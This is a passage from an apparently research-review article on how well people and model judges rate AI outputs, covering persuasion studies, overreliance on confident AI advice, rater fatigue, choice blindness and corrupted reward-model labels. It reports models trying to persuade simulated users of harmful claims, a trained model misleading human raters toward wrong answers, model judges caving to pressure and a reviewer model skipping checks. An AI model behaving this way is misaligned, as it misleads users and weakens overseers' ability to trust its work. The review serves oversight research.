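For the other comparison, 12 graduate students read 125 of the conversations and judged where the target stood at each turn. Their judgments matched the target's own report 76 percent of the time, which shows that a model's score usually fits what it has written. It does not show that a person would have changed their mind at the same point, because nobody tried to persuade the students. The scores also sometimes failed to match the text. One model reported complete support for the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach, but wrote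 only that the claim could be a useful teaching tool if presented as a humorous exaggeration and followed by the facts.

In an appendix to the same paper, Bozdag and colleagues used Anthropic's ratings to pair arguments for the same claim, then asked three models which argument in each pair had persuaded people more. The models were right between 49 and 55 percent of the time, close to guessing. The researchers conclude that models' direct judgments are unreliable and that the paper's conversations work better. But the pairs rely on the same noisy ratings as the reanalysis, so some of the "more persuasive" arguments probably scored higher only because of who happened to read them.

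The conversations are still useful for comparing models as targets. GPT-4o resisted false claims far better than Llama-3.3-70B, perhaps because its training had fixed the relevant facts more firmly. A human reader may never have known those facts. A researcher who tested only GPT-4o would conclude that arguments for false claims mostly fail, even if they persuaded people.

### Emotional appeal

The large experiments suggest that, at least in text, emotion changes people's opinions less than information does, so it may separate people from model judges less than one would expect. When Anthropic gave its models four different instructions for writing arguments, emotional and rhetorical language worked less well than reasoning and evidence, even when the evidence was inaccurate. The most persuasive arguments overall came from the instruction that allowed the model to invent facts and sources.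 The comparison does not isolate the effect of emotion, because the instruction that called for emotional appeals also asked for logic and credibility.

The 2025 experiments compared eight instructions. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive, and no other strategy added more than 1.4. The other strategies included storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking open questions and sharing personal experiences). The last two did worse than the plain instruction. A model may be bad at them, but human persuaders show a similar pattern. In 71 percent of the human conversations in the 2026 study, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or sympathetic listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest, though the persuaders chose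 their own approach, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Information and emotion are also hard to separate. In the donation experiment, Claude had instructions to explain concretely what a gift would achieve, but participants rated it above the canvassers on emotional impact as well as information. They may have given higher marks on everything to a partner who had convinced them, or they may have found the facts about children moving.

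Chen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of people and models. They had a model label the type of appeal in each reply. Purely emotional replies changed the poster's mind in 41.7 percent of cases, but the eight models accepted only 24.3 percent of them on average. This looks like a human weakness that models mostly lack. However, only about 60 replies, or 1 percent of the data, were purely emotional, so the human figure has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. The models also accepted replies that combined emotion with personal experience or authority slightly more often than people did, which suggests that emotional appeals can sway model judges too.

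None of these experiments shows how emotion affects people who mark answers as right or wrong. A rater might pass weak work out of sympathy without changing their mind about the subject, and a test of political opinions would not detect that. For now, the evidence gives more reason to worry about answers crowded with facts that raters have no time to check than about emotional appeals.

### Counting attempts instead of successes

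Some persuasion is too dangerous to test on people. For example, no ethics board would approve a study of how well a model recruits people for a terrorist group. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by measuring whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. They count any text as an attempt if it seems meant to change or strengthen someone's beliefs, feelings about a subject or plans.

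The Attempt to Persuade Eval uses three models. The model under test is told to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, who starts out strongly opposed, with a belief in the statement between 0 and 20 out of 100. A third reads the conversation and decides whether the latest message is an attempt to persuade, and a separate check identifies refusals. The 600 statements range from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence. Many leading models tried to persuade the user of harmful statements, including some on topics where they would refuse a direct request for help.

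Kowal and colleagues argue that persuasive success is the wrong thing to measure for this purpose. An argument that fails with one person may work on another, and a model can send it to millions of people at little cost. They also doubt that a simulated user's reported beliefs are good evidence of a person's. Their method uses the simulated user only to keep the conversation going, and the judge assesses the text rather than a reader's state of mind. This task suits a model judge better, and the researchers report high agreement between their judge and human annotators.

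Counting attempts to persuade leaves out how many people an argument convinces, how far their views shift and for how long. It also counts a clumsy argument the same as a brilliant one. In the reading task in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model had to argue for its chosen answer both before and after training. A judge counting attempts would have found one in nearly every output both times, and would have missed that people accepted far more of the wrong answers after training.

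## Trust in confident explanations and wrong advice

Experiments with factual questions can show when persuasion leads people to wrong answers, because facts can be checked in a way that political opinions can't. But a person who accepts a wrong answer has not necessarily judged badly. If a model is right nine times out of ten on questions that a person can't answer, it is sensible to follow it every time, even though one answer in ten will be wrong. Overreliance means accepting a system's wrong answer when one could have known it was wrong.

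To measure overreliance, researchers compare how often people accept wrong advice, how often they accept right advice, and how they answer with no advice. Someone who accepts 80 percent of both right and wrong advice cannot tell them apart. Accepting 90 percent of right advice but 45 percent of wrong advice shows some ability to distinguish them. Researchers use the answers people give without advice to work out how many errors the advice caused. If 30 percent of people would have chosen the wrong option without advice, the advice accounts for only about 15 of those 45 percentage points.

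In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants answered hard multiple-choice questions after reading an answer and explanation from one of two older models, GPT-3.5 or PaLM2. They gave the model's answer 82 percent of the time. This high rate of agreement is poor evidence of overreliance, because most participants lacked the knowledge to do better. When they overruled the model, they were right only 33 percent of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39 percent of the time.

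### Paid persuaders in a quiz

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) made all three comparisons. In the main study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz on trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two options per question and a reward for correct answers. Of these, 180 worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

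| Quiz takers' accuracy | Claude as persuader | Person as persuader |
|---|---|---|
| With right advice | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Alone | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| With wrong advice | 55.1% | 62.4% |

Wrong advice from Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, about twice as much as wrong advice from a person. Assuming Claude's wrong advice never led anyone to the right answer by accident, about one in five people who would have answered correctly on their own got the answer wrong after receiving it. These people had the knowledge they needed, so this is overreliance in the strict sense.

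Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for more often when it was right (88.6 percent of the time) than when it was wrong (45.7 percent). With two options, these rates should be consistent with the accuracy figures, but some differ by several points, possibly because of the forecasts. In a second study, wrong advice from another model, DeepSeek v3, lowered accuracy from 75.3 to 57.8 percent.

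With each further question, quiz takers followed Claude's wrong advice about 1.6 percentage points less often, while their use of its right advice barely changed. Those who had stayed at least 80 percent sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterwards. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people can learn to distrust a model from the questions they can answer themselves.

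### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how far such learning goes in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others, and never with the rest. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched.

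The first two experiments involved 251 students. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95 percent changed their answer on the fifth question if the assistant had always been right, and 61 percent did if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 90 and 89 percent. But participants had felt very unsure about that question, and the researchers estimated that about 40 percent would have changed their answer by chance.

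The third experiment gives stronger evidence of overreliance, because each participant's fifth question was one they had already answered correctly. Their average confidence in those answers was 95 percent. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to get either a conversation or a one-line hint that named an answer without a reason.

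| Gave up their correct answer | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, nearly half of the participants switched from an answer they had been almost certain of to one from an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row. The difference between 38 and 48 percent could be chance, so the bad record probably did not make the assistant more persuasive, but it did not detectably make it less persuasive either. The hints changed far fewer people's answers than the conversations did, so the arguments mattered as well as the recommendation.

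People recognized some bad arguments. In the first four conversations without feedback, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted 81 percent of the right answers it argued for and 48 percent of the wrong ones. But rejecting some of its advice did not make them trust it less later. This seems to conflict with the quiz, where people did become more resistant. One possible reason is that Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant had been confidently wrong about half of them, which made it hard for participants to judge from their own knowledge how often the assistant was right.

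A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, and everyone received feedback. Participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83 percent of cases and with the human advisors in 65 percent. A perfect record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped people. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90 percent of participants if it had always been right and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51 and 45 percent. The difference may be partly because people explained even correct answers badly. When arguing for a true answer, human advisors made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, and the models did so in about 5 percent. No human advisor was consistently misleading, so the study does not show whether people would tolerate a person who was always wrong.

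Many human raters, like the participants without feedback, do not learn which of their verdicts were mistaken. Developers often ask for ratings because they have no answer key to check the outputs against. A rater could judge hundreds of outputs from the same policy without learning that its confident answers are often wrong.

### Confident wording and longer explanations

Conversations combine many influences, so they can't isolate the features of a text that make people trust it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo raised the problem of assertive answers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), and later experiments varied the wording directly. Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 people answers in nine versions, combining three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure", "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants estimated the probability that each answer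 was right, and their estimates rose with each increase in stated confidence and in explanation length.

The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. With the models' ordinary explanations, they scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

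Trusting confident wording is reasonable if the wording reflects how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, and people's estimates became more accurate. When the wording doesn't match, it is a poor guide. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer thousands of questions in five languages and express how sure they were. When GPT-4o sounded certain or nearly certain, it was wrong 15 percent of the time. Two Llama 3.1 models were wrong 39 and 49 percent of the time when they sounded that sure.

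Rathi and colleagues also tested how people react to wording alone. Bilingual participants saw a hard geography question and the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", but not the answer. They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They often relied on confident openings in every language. They were also more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on its English translation, probably because Japanese speakers routinely hedge more. In earlier work that the paper cites, people relied even more on plain statements with no expression of confidence. Training a model to avoid words like "definitely" would therefore not solve the problem.

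The quiz conversations provide some evidence from natural text. Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than human persuaders did, which statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its nearly 8-point lead over them. Hedging words made no detectable difference. But DeepSeek used such extreme words even more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall, so Liu and colleagues warn that the words may only reflect some other feature of the models' style.

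An AI system's certainty can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the system's certainty was high than when it was low. Whether the system's advice was correct made a smaller difference, about 0.14 points.

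Showing people an AI's uncertainty does not always make them more cautious. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty about a whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale. Showing it for each word or word fragment had no significant effect on confidence, and people agreed with the AI more often. A developer who adds warnings would therefore need to test whether they make people less likely to accept wrong answers specifically.

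### Explanations mislead model judges too

Model judges also accept more wrong answers when someone adds a plausible explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that can process images. Each judge saw an image, a question and an answer, but no answer key. The researchers changed only the explanation.

On average, the judges accepted 57.6 percent of wrong answers without an explanation and 70.3 percent with a plain justification. They also accepted more right answers, up from 76.7 to 87.4 percent. The explanations made the judges more likely to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, who gave higher estimates of correctness after longer explanations without becoming more discerning. The model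 experiment had no human judges, so we can't compare the sizes of the two effects.

The judges were responding to text that appeared to support the particular answer, since generic text made them slightly less likely to accept it. Deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better on average than plain justifications, so the result is relevant to ordinary training, where a policy may explain its answers without anyone asking it to persuade.

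Some model judges accept wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly themselves. On a set of easy questions, the models answered 93 percent correctly on their own. When they judged wrong answers to the same questions, they rejected 84 percent if the answer came with no explanation but only 77 percent if it came with a persuasive one. This is overreliance by the definition used for people. It also fits the consultancy results of Khan and colleagues, in which more persuasive arguments made GPT-4-Turbo a less accurate judge.

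The effect varied greatly between models and was largest in the open ones. Two of the six commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna became more accepting on another set of images. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the problem first, helped on average but not in every case. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could miss the problem. Accuracy fell by less than two points because judges also accepted more right answers, which offset most of the extra wrong ones they accepted.

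Cai and colleagues varied explanations but did not test confident wording separately. Models probably share some of the human tendency to trust confident wording, since Fein and colleagues found problems with overconfidence even in high-quality reward models.

### Ratings that follow the advertisement

Human ratings can also be influenced by things that don't appear in the output. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models after reading a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them read an accurate page. Another third read about a more capable model than the one they were using, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. The rest read about a less capable model.

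Participants worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a picture with an image generator, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms. They rated the model's usefulness and intelligence before and after. GPT-5 then scored their finished work against a rubric.

The description changed people's expectations before they used the model. People who expected too much of their model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who expected too little. After three tasks, both groups had more realistic views, but a gap remained. The gap is striking because the group with inflated expectations was using weaker models on average. People could only be led to expect a better model than theirs if one existed, which ruled out those using the best model.

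By contrast, GPT-5's scores were higher when participants had used a more capable model, and the description had no statistically significant effect. The estimate of the description's effect was imprecise, so a moderate effect on people's work remains possible.

Morabito and colleagues also found that participants raised their ratings of the model when it exceeded their expectations and when they came to feel more capable of working with it. The quality of participants' work, as scored by GPT-5, did not predict the change in ratings. The researchers conclude that user ratings measure expectations at least as much as the model itself.

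That conclusion may be too strong, because the quality scores were noisy. GPT-5's scores correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about the same as the human raters' scores correlated with one another. For work done with GPT models, the correlation was 0.18, not distinguishable from zero. Noise weakens any measured link between quality and ratings, so quality may matter more to users than the results suggest.

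Another difference is that participants rated a model they had used, while GPT-5 rated a piece of work. A judge that receives only an acronym and a rubric cannot react to the description on the page, which is irrelevant to whether the acronym is funny. A researcher who replaced the users' ratings with such a judge's scores would get a measurement free of this bias, but would not discover that the bias exists. To isolate the effect of the description, researchers would need people and a model judge to score the same finished work, with and without the page.

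The bias matters most for ratings that users give inside a product, where they know which model they are using. Researchers can prevent it in many other ratings by hiding the model's identity, as Wen and colleagues did with their raters, but only if people can't recognize the model from its style. Where hiding the identity is impractical, Morabito and colleagues suggest measuring expectations alongside the rating so that researchers can adjust for them.

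### Cues in the text and cues in the situation

The experiments suggest that a model judge might not show a human weakness either because the cue that misleads people doesn't sway it or because it never receives that cue. Confident wording, length and plausible explanations are in the text the judge reads, so they can mislead it, and researchers can measure how much by changing the text. The advertised quality of a model and the record of its past advice are part of the person's situation. A judge that sees only one output at a time doesn't receive them, so its scores can't be used to measure how they affect people.

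Model judges that seem to resist the influence of reputation may just not have been told whose work they are scoring. Researchers can supply some situational cues as text, for instance by adding the name of the model being scored or a list of its past mistakes to the judge's instructions. Cai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which model judges reacted to statements about an answer's source or how recent it was.

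The user's experience of working with the model is harder to reproduce. A researcher can write in a prompt that the user feels more capable afterward, but the judge has not done that work, so its score would only show how it interprets the description. Researchers would need users' own ratings to learn whether the experience affects those ratings in the same way.

After giving four wrong answers, the always-wrong assistant talked 48 percent of people out of a correct answer when they had received no feedback, but only 21 percent when they had. The assistant had the same instructions in both groups, so its arguments were probably similar. A judge that read only the final conversations would probably rate them about equally persuasive, so a researcher who relied on that judge would not learn that feedback had more than halved the share of people the assistant misled.

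## Fatigue, time pressure and inattention in rating work

Model judges also do not share human raters' working conditions. Researchers often mention tired, hurried and inattentive raters together, but their problems differ. Tired raters get worse as a session goes on. Hurried raters have too little time for each item from the start. Inattentive raters may lose track of which answer they chose even when they are fresh and unhurried. Breaks may help tired raters, but they don't help a rater who has three minutes to check a long text.

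### Whether raters get worse during a session

People get worse at monitoring tasks over time, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The idea dates from the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. In later experiments, observers who watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps also did worse after half an hour. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 percent in 30 minutes of monotonous work.

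It is less clear that this decline happens in real jobs. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) lists only four earlier studies of people at work, two of which found no decline. The new study followed 360 experts who examined the mammograms of just over a million women at their own pace. Their cancer detection rate stayed level over as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break. They also got faster, going from 74 to 55 seconds per case, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7 to 3.2 percent, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

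One explanation is that the experts gradually wanted more evidence before recalling anyone. A similar shift among raters of model outputs could do more harm. Fewer than 1 percent of the women had a cancer that screening detected, so most of the recalls the experts dropped were unnecessary. But half the answers a rater sees can be wrong, and a rater who wants more evidence before rejecting an answer will accept more of the wrong ones. The approval rate would then rise during the session even though the model had not changed.

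Data labeling is closer to rating, and the results conflict. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analyzed about nine million image annotations by paid online workers. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy fell from 97.9 to 96.6 percent for describing images but rose from 88.1 to 89.0 percent for checking other workers' answers. The researchers measured change over each worker's whole time on the project, often several weeks, so a decline within each day could have averaged out. The workers could also stop whenever they liked, unlike someone on a fixed shift.

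In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, in seven batches over ten weeks. Their agreement fell from 92 to 60 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests that they had stopped thinking about each tweet. They also sped up, but mostly before agreement fell. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three labeled a tweet. Agreement was 98 when they labeled it within a minute of each other and 65 when they were more than a day apart.

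The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, so the students may have been busy rather than tired. Agreement is also different from accuracy, and near-perfect agreement within the same minute could mean that the students were sitting together. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports a smaller check, in which two annotators marked annoying phrasing in research papers. One used the label "annoying" more often in the second batch, labeled on a different day, but at a steady rate within each batch. The other annotator's rate was steady after the first fifth of the work.

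Rating speed is a poor measure of accuracy in these studies. The people who rated translations in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) got slightly faster as they went on, which the researchers attribute to learning. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), labeling times dropped within about the first 25 tweets, too early for fatigue to be a likely cause. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* tracked how long its readers spent on each pair of stories to check for fatigue, but a steady pace does not show that the quality of their judgments held up.

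As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured how the accuracy of people rating language models changes during a session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit ratings for changes in the rater's state, but treats distortion from those changes as a possibility. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates tired annotators by assuming that each level of fatigue lowers performance by 2 or 4 percent. Fatigue plausibly damages RLHF data, but the size of any effect is unknown.

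### How much time a rating needs

Time limits are easier to study because researchers can set them. Wen and colleagues gave raters three or ten minutes in every condition, so their experiment cannot show how many more wrong answers raters would have caught with more time.

The reading questions in that experiment came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which did vary the time. Some workers had 40 seconds to search the passage and five more to choose among four options. They earned 20 cents for each correct answer and averaged $1.03 per ten questions, so they got about five in ten right. With no time limit, the majority vote of three new readers was right 93.5 percent of the time. The gap exaggerates the effect of time, partly because a vote of three is usually more accurate than one person, and partly because question writers earned a bonus for questions that the hurried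 workers got wrong.

Time limits can be harmless or even useful on easier judgments. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, found that time limits improved online workers' judgments of whether documents were relevant to a search topic, and that 25 to 30 seconds per document worked best. Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, found no significant difference between limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds. People can often tell what a document is about at a glance, but they need longer to check whether a long story supports an answer.

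In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants with enough time did better at evaluating the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of material. But among them, people who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0 percent on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3 percent for people without one. The researchers advise caution about this difference, which was one of several comparisons.

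Time pressure also affects how people use advice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by following logical rules. An AI recommended a medicine either before participants chose or after they had made an initial choice. In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 316 people to work with or without time pressure. Under pressure, people overrelied on the AI more when its advice came first than in the other conditions. Without pressure, this difference did not appear. A likely reason is that people start from the recommendation and adjust away from it, and hurried people stop adjusting sooner. Most raters also read the model's answer before working out their own.

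An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated between five minutes with a timer and five minutes without one. Once participants had worked under time pressure, their behavior stayed much the same after the timer disappeared. If raters react similarly, giving them more time may not immediately make them more careful.

Some people hurry even without a formal time limit. Users of AI agents interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked less when they were rushed or the stakes seemed low, and one described becoming "more mindless" under time pressure. These users had their own work to finish, so paid raters may behave differently. A direct test, which is still missing, would give raters different amounts of time to judge the same model outputs and use an answer key to compare their false positive rates.

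### Choices that people do not recognize

A rater with plenty of time may still have little insight into their own judgment. In earlier "choice blindness" experiments, people picked the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph, and most explained why they had chosen that one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied this method to the comparisons that developers use for RLHF.

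Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. After some choices, Wu showed participants one response on a new page, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked them to explain why. On four trials per person, it was the response they had rejected. The page had no A or B label and did not show the other response, so participants had to rely on memory.

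Participants reported the swap in 18 of 200 cases, so 91 percent went unnoticed by this measure, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised that response as "specific and accurate".

That participant had clearly accepted the substitute, but most had not. The written reasons fell into four groups:

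| What the participant wrote | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not their choice | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the substituted response | 21.0% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match either | 35.5% |

The second row suggests that many people remembered their original reasons, whether or not they noticed the change. Some may have noticed and said nothing, since nine people who had reported no swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu rightly argues that silent doubts make no difference to training, because rating platforms record only the choice. The experiment shows that a written explanation is weak evidence that the recorded choice is the one the rater meant to make. It does not show that 91 percent of ratings are unreliable, because in ordinary rating nobody swaps the choice after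 the rater makes it.

Wu then tested 15 models as judges on 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose a response and gave its reasons. The experimenter then calmly congratulated it on preferring the other response and asked for more detail. Nine models almost always corrected the experimenter, accepting the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 percent.

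The comparison with people is uneven because the models' earlier choices and reasons were still in the text they received. Human participants would probably have caught more swaps too if they could have scrolled back to their choices. When Wu had the models first give only a letter, without reasons, four of them accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, although six models still noticed the swap almost every time.

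Pressure had a much larger effect on the models. In another condition, the experimenter described the model's choice correctly but said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the 13 models that Wu tested properly, the median model gave in 91.4 percent of the time. Wu did not put people under the same pressure, so the experiment cannot show whether people or models give in more often. A model judge would not face this pressure if it scored each item once with nobody arguing back, but it might if it discussed its verdicts with the model it was rating.

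### What swapped labels do to a reward model

To see how unreliable labels affect training, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained two reward models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. On test pairs with unaltered labels, Wu measured the models' accuracy (how often they scored the preferred response higher) and their margin (how much higher they scored it on average).

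Wu had to swap 16.3 percent of labels to halve the small model's margin and 32.6 percent to halve the larger model's. Accuracy changed much less. The small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20 percent and 4.5 points with 30 percent. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably not suspect a problem.

The formula for reward models explains the difference. If 90% of people prefer A to B, A should score about 2.2 points higher. If 30% of the labels are swapped at random, A wins 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% of comparisons, and its lead falls to 0.7 points. The lead has shrunk by more than two-thirds, but A still scores higher, so accuracy on this pair does not change.

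In Wu's experiment, swapping labels reversed some preferences as well as shrinking margins, so a developer could not correct the scores by multiplying them. With 10 percent of labels swapped, the small model disagreed with the version trained on clean labels on 11 percent of test pairs. With 30 percent swapped, it disagreed on 20 percent. It also relied more on length, a cue that remains available when better information is lost.

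Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt, with the clean reward model as the gold standard. When 50 percent of the labels were swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, as expected, because labels reversed at random in half of the pairs contain no information about which answer is better. But that reward model still gave its chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so the failure was not visible in its own scores.

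Wu swapped these labels artificially, so the 91 percent from the human experiment doesn't measure how many labels are wrong in real data. But serious corruption has gone unnoticed before. Wu cites a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People discovered it months after release by inspecting the data by hand.

Real human inconsistency may also be less random than Wu's main swaps. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent ratings in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Random errors would be less likely to change so many verdicts, though this does not show which verdicts were right.

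### When the hard items come last

The direction of errors matters most when fatigue and difficulty coincide. Suppose a rater compares 200 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. In 100 easy pairs, the wrong answer is obvious. In 100 hard pairs, it is longer and more confident than the right one, and only careful checking exposes it. The rater does the easy pairs first and mislabels five. The rater is tired when starting the hard pairs, and in 55 of them simply picks the longer answer. Of the 60 wrong labels, at least 55 therefore favor the longer answer.

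Now suppose another rater also makes 60 errors, but at random, with 30 in each group. A reward model that can recognize the two groups, and learns the average preference in each, would give these results:

| | Random errors | Hard pairs last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on easy pairs | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Wrong labels on hard pairs | 30 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Right answer's lead on easy pairs | 0.85 points | 2.94 points |
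| Right answer's lead on hard pairs | 0.85 points | −0.20 points |
| Agreement with new labels made the same way | 70% | 75% |

Random errors weaken the preference for right answers but do not reverse it. When the hard pairs come last, the reward model learns to prefer long, confident wrong answers, and more labels of the same kind would not correct this. The reward model with the reversed preference also scores better on the usual accuracy check, because it agrees with its raters more often.

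The reversal comes from a shortcut that leads raters to favor the same kind of answer repeatedly. Tiredness alone would not produce it, because a rater who only guessed would get about half of the hard pairs right and show no preference either way.

Raters who can postpone hard items could easily end up doing them last. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention that radiologists may set difficult cases aside, which could have distorted an earlier study of fatigue. Showing pairs to each rater in random order would largely fix the problem in this example. If a fresh rater mislabeled 5 percent of the hard pairs and a tired one 55 percent, an even mix of fresh and tired labels would contain 30 percent errors, and the correct answer would again get most of the labels.

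Wu's experiment gives some reason to worry about wrong labels on hard items. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins, the small reward model's preferences reversed on 40 percent of test pairs. Swapping the 30 percent with the largest margins reversed only 23 percent. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close calls.

### What a model judge has instead of a shift

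A model judge does not tire as it rates more items, so a long run cannot reproduce a tired rater's errors. Developers usually send it each item as a separate request, and it processes every request with the same parameters and no memory of earlier ones. The order of the items therefore has no effect on its ratings.

Order can affect a model judge's verdicts within a single request. Some of Khan and colleagues' weaker judges changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. If a developer puts 50 items into one request to save money, the earlier items and verdicts become part of the input for later ones and may influence them. A judge may also miss a detail in the middle of a very long input. These effects can look like fatigue, but a developer can remove many of them by splitting the request or averaging over both orders, whereas these methods can't remove a person's tiredness.

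Models can also skip checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a reviewer model that could look up source data before approving a draft. Thirty percent of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the model looked something up in all 40 reviews. When they gave a rate of 3 percent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5 percent of cases. The model corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error. This resembles a rater who stops checking because mistakes seem rare. But the study tested only one model, and the instructions stated the cost of checking, so skipping the lookup may have been a reasonable response to the false error rate.

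Telling a model to hurry has a milder effect. According to *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), nearly all the models tested wrote shorter answers when the prompt called a task urgent. The average reduction was 5.5 to 10.6 percent, depending on the questions. Shorter reasoning might leave out a useful check, but the model still processes the whole input, whereas a person with 40 seconds for a long passage never sees most of it.

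### Raters who use language models

Some human raters may already be submitting a model's judgments as their own. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarize research abstracts. By recording keystrokes and running a classifier on the finished summaries, they estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model.

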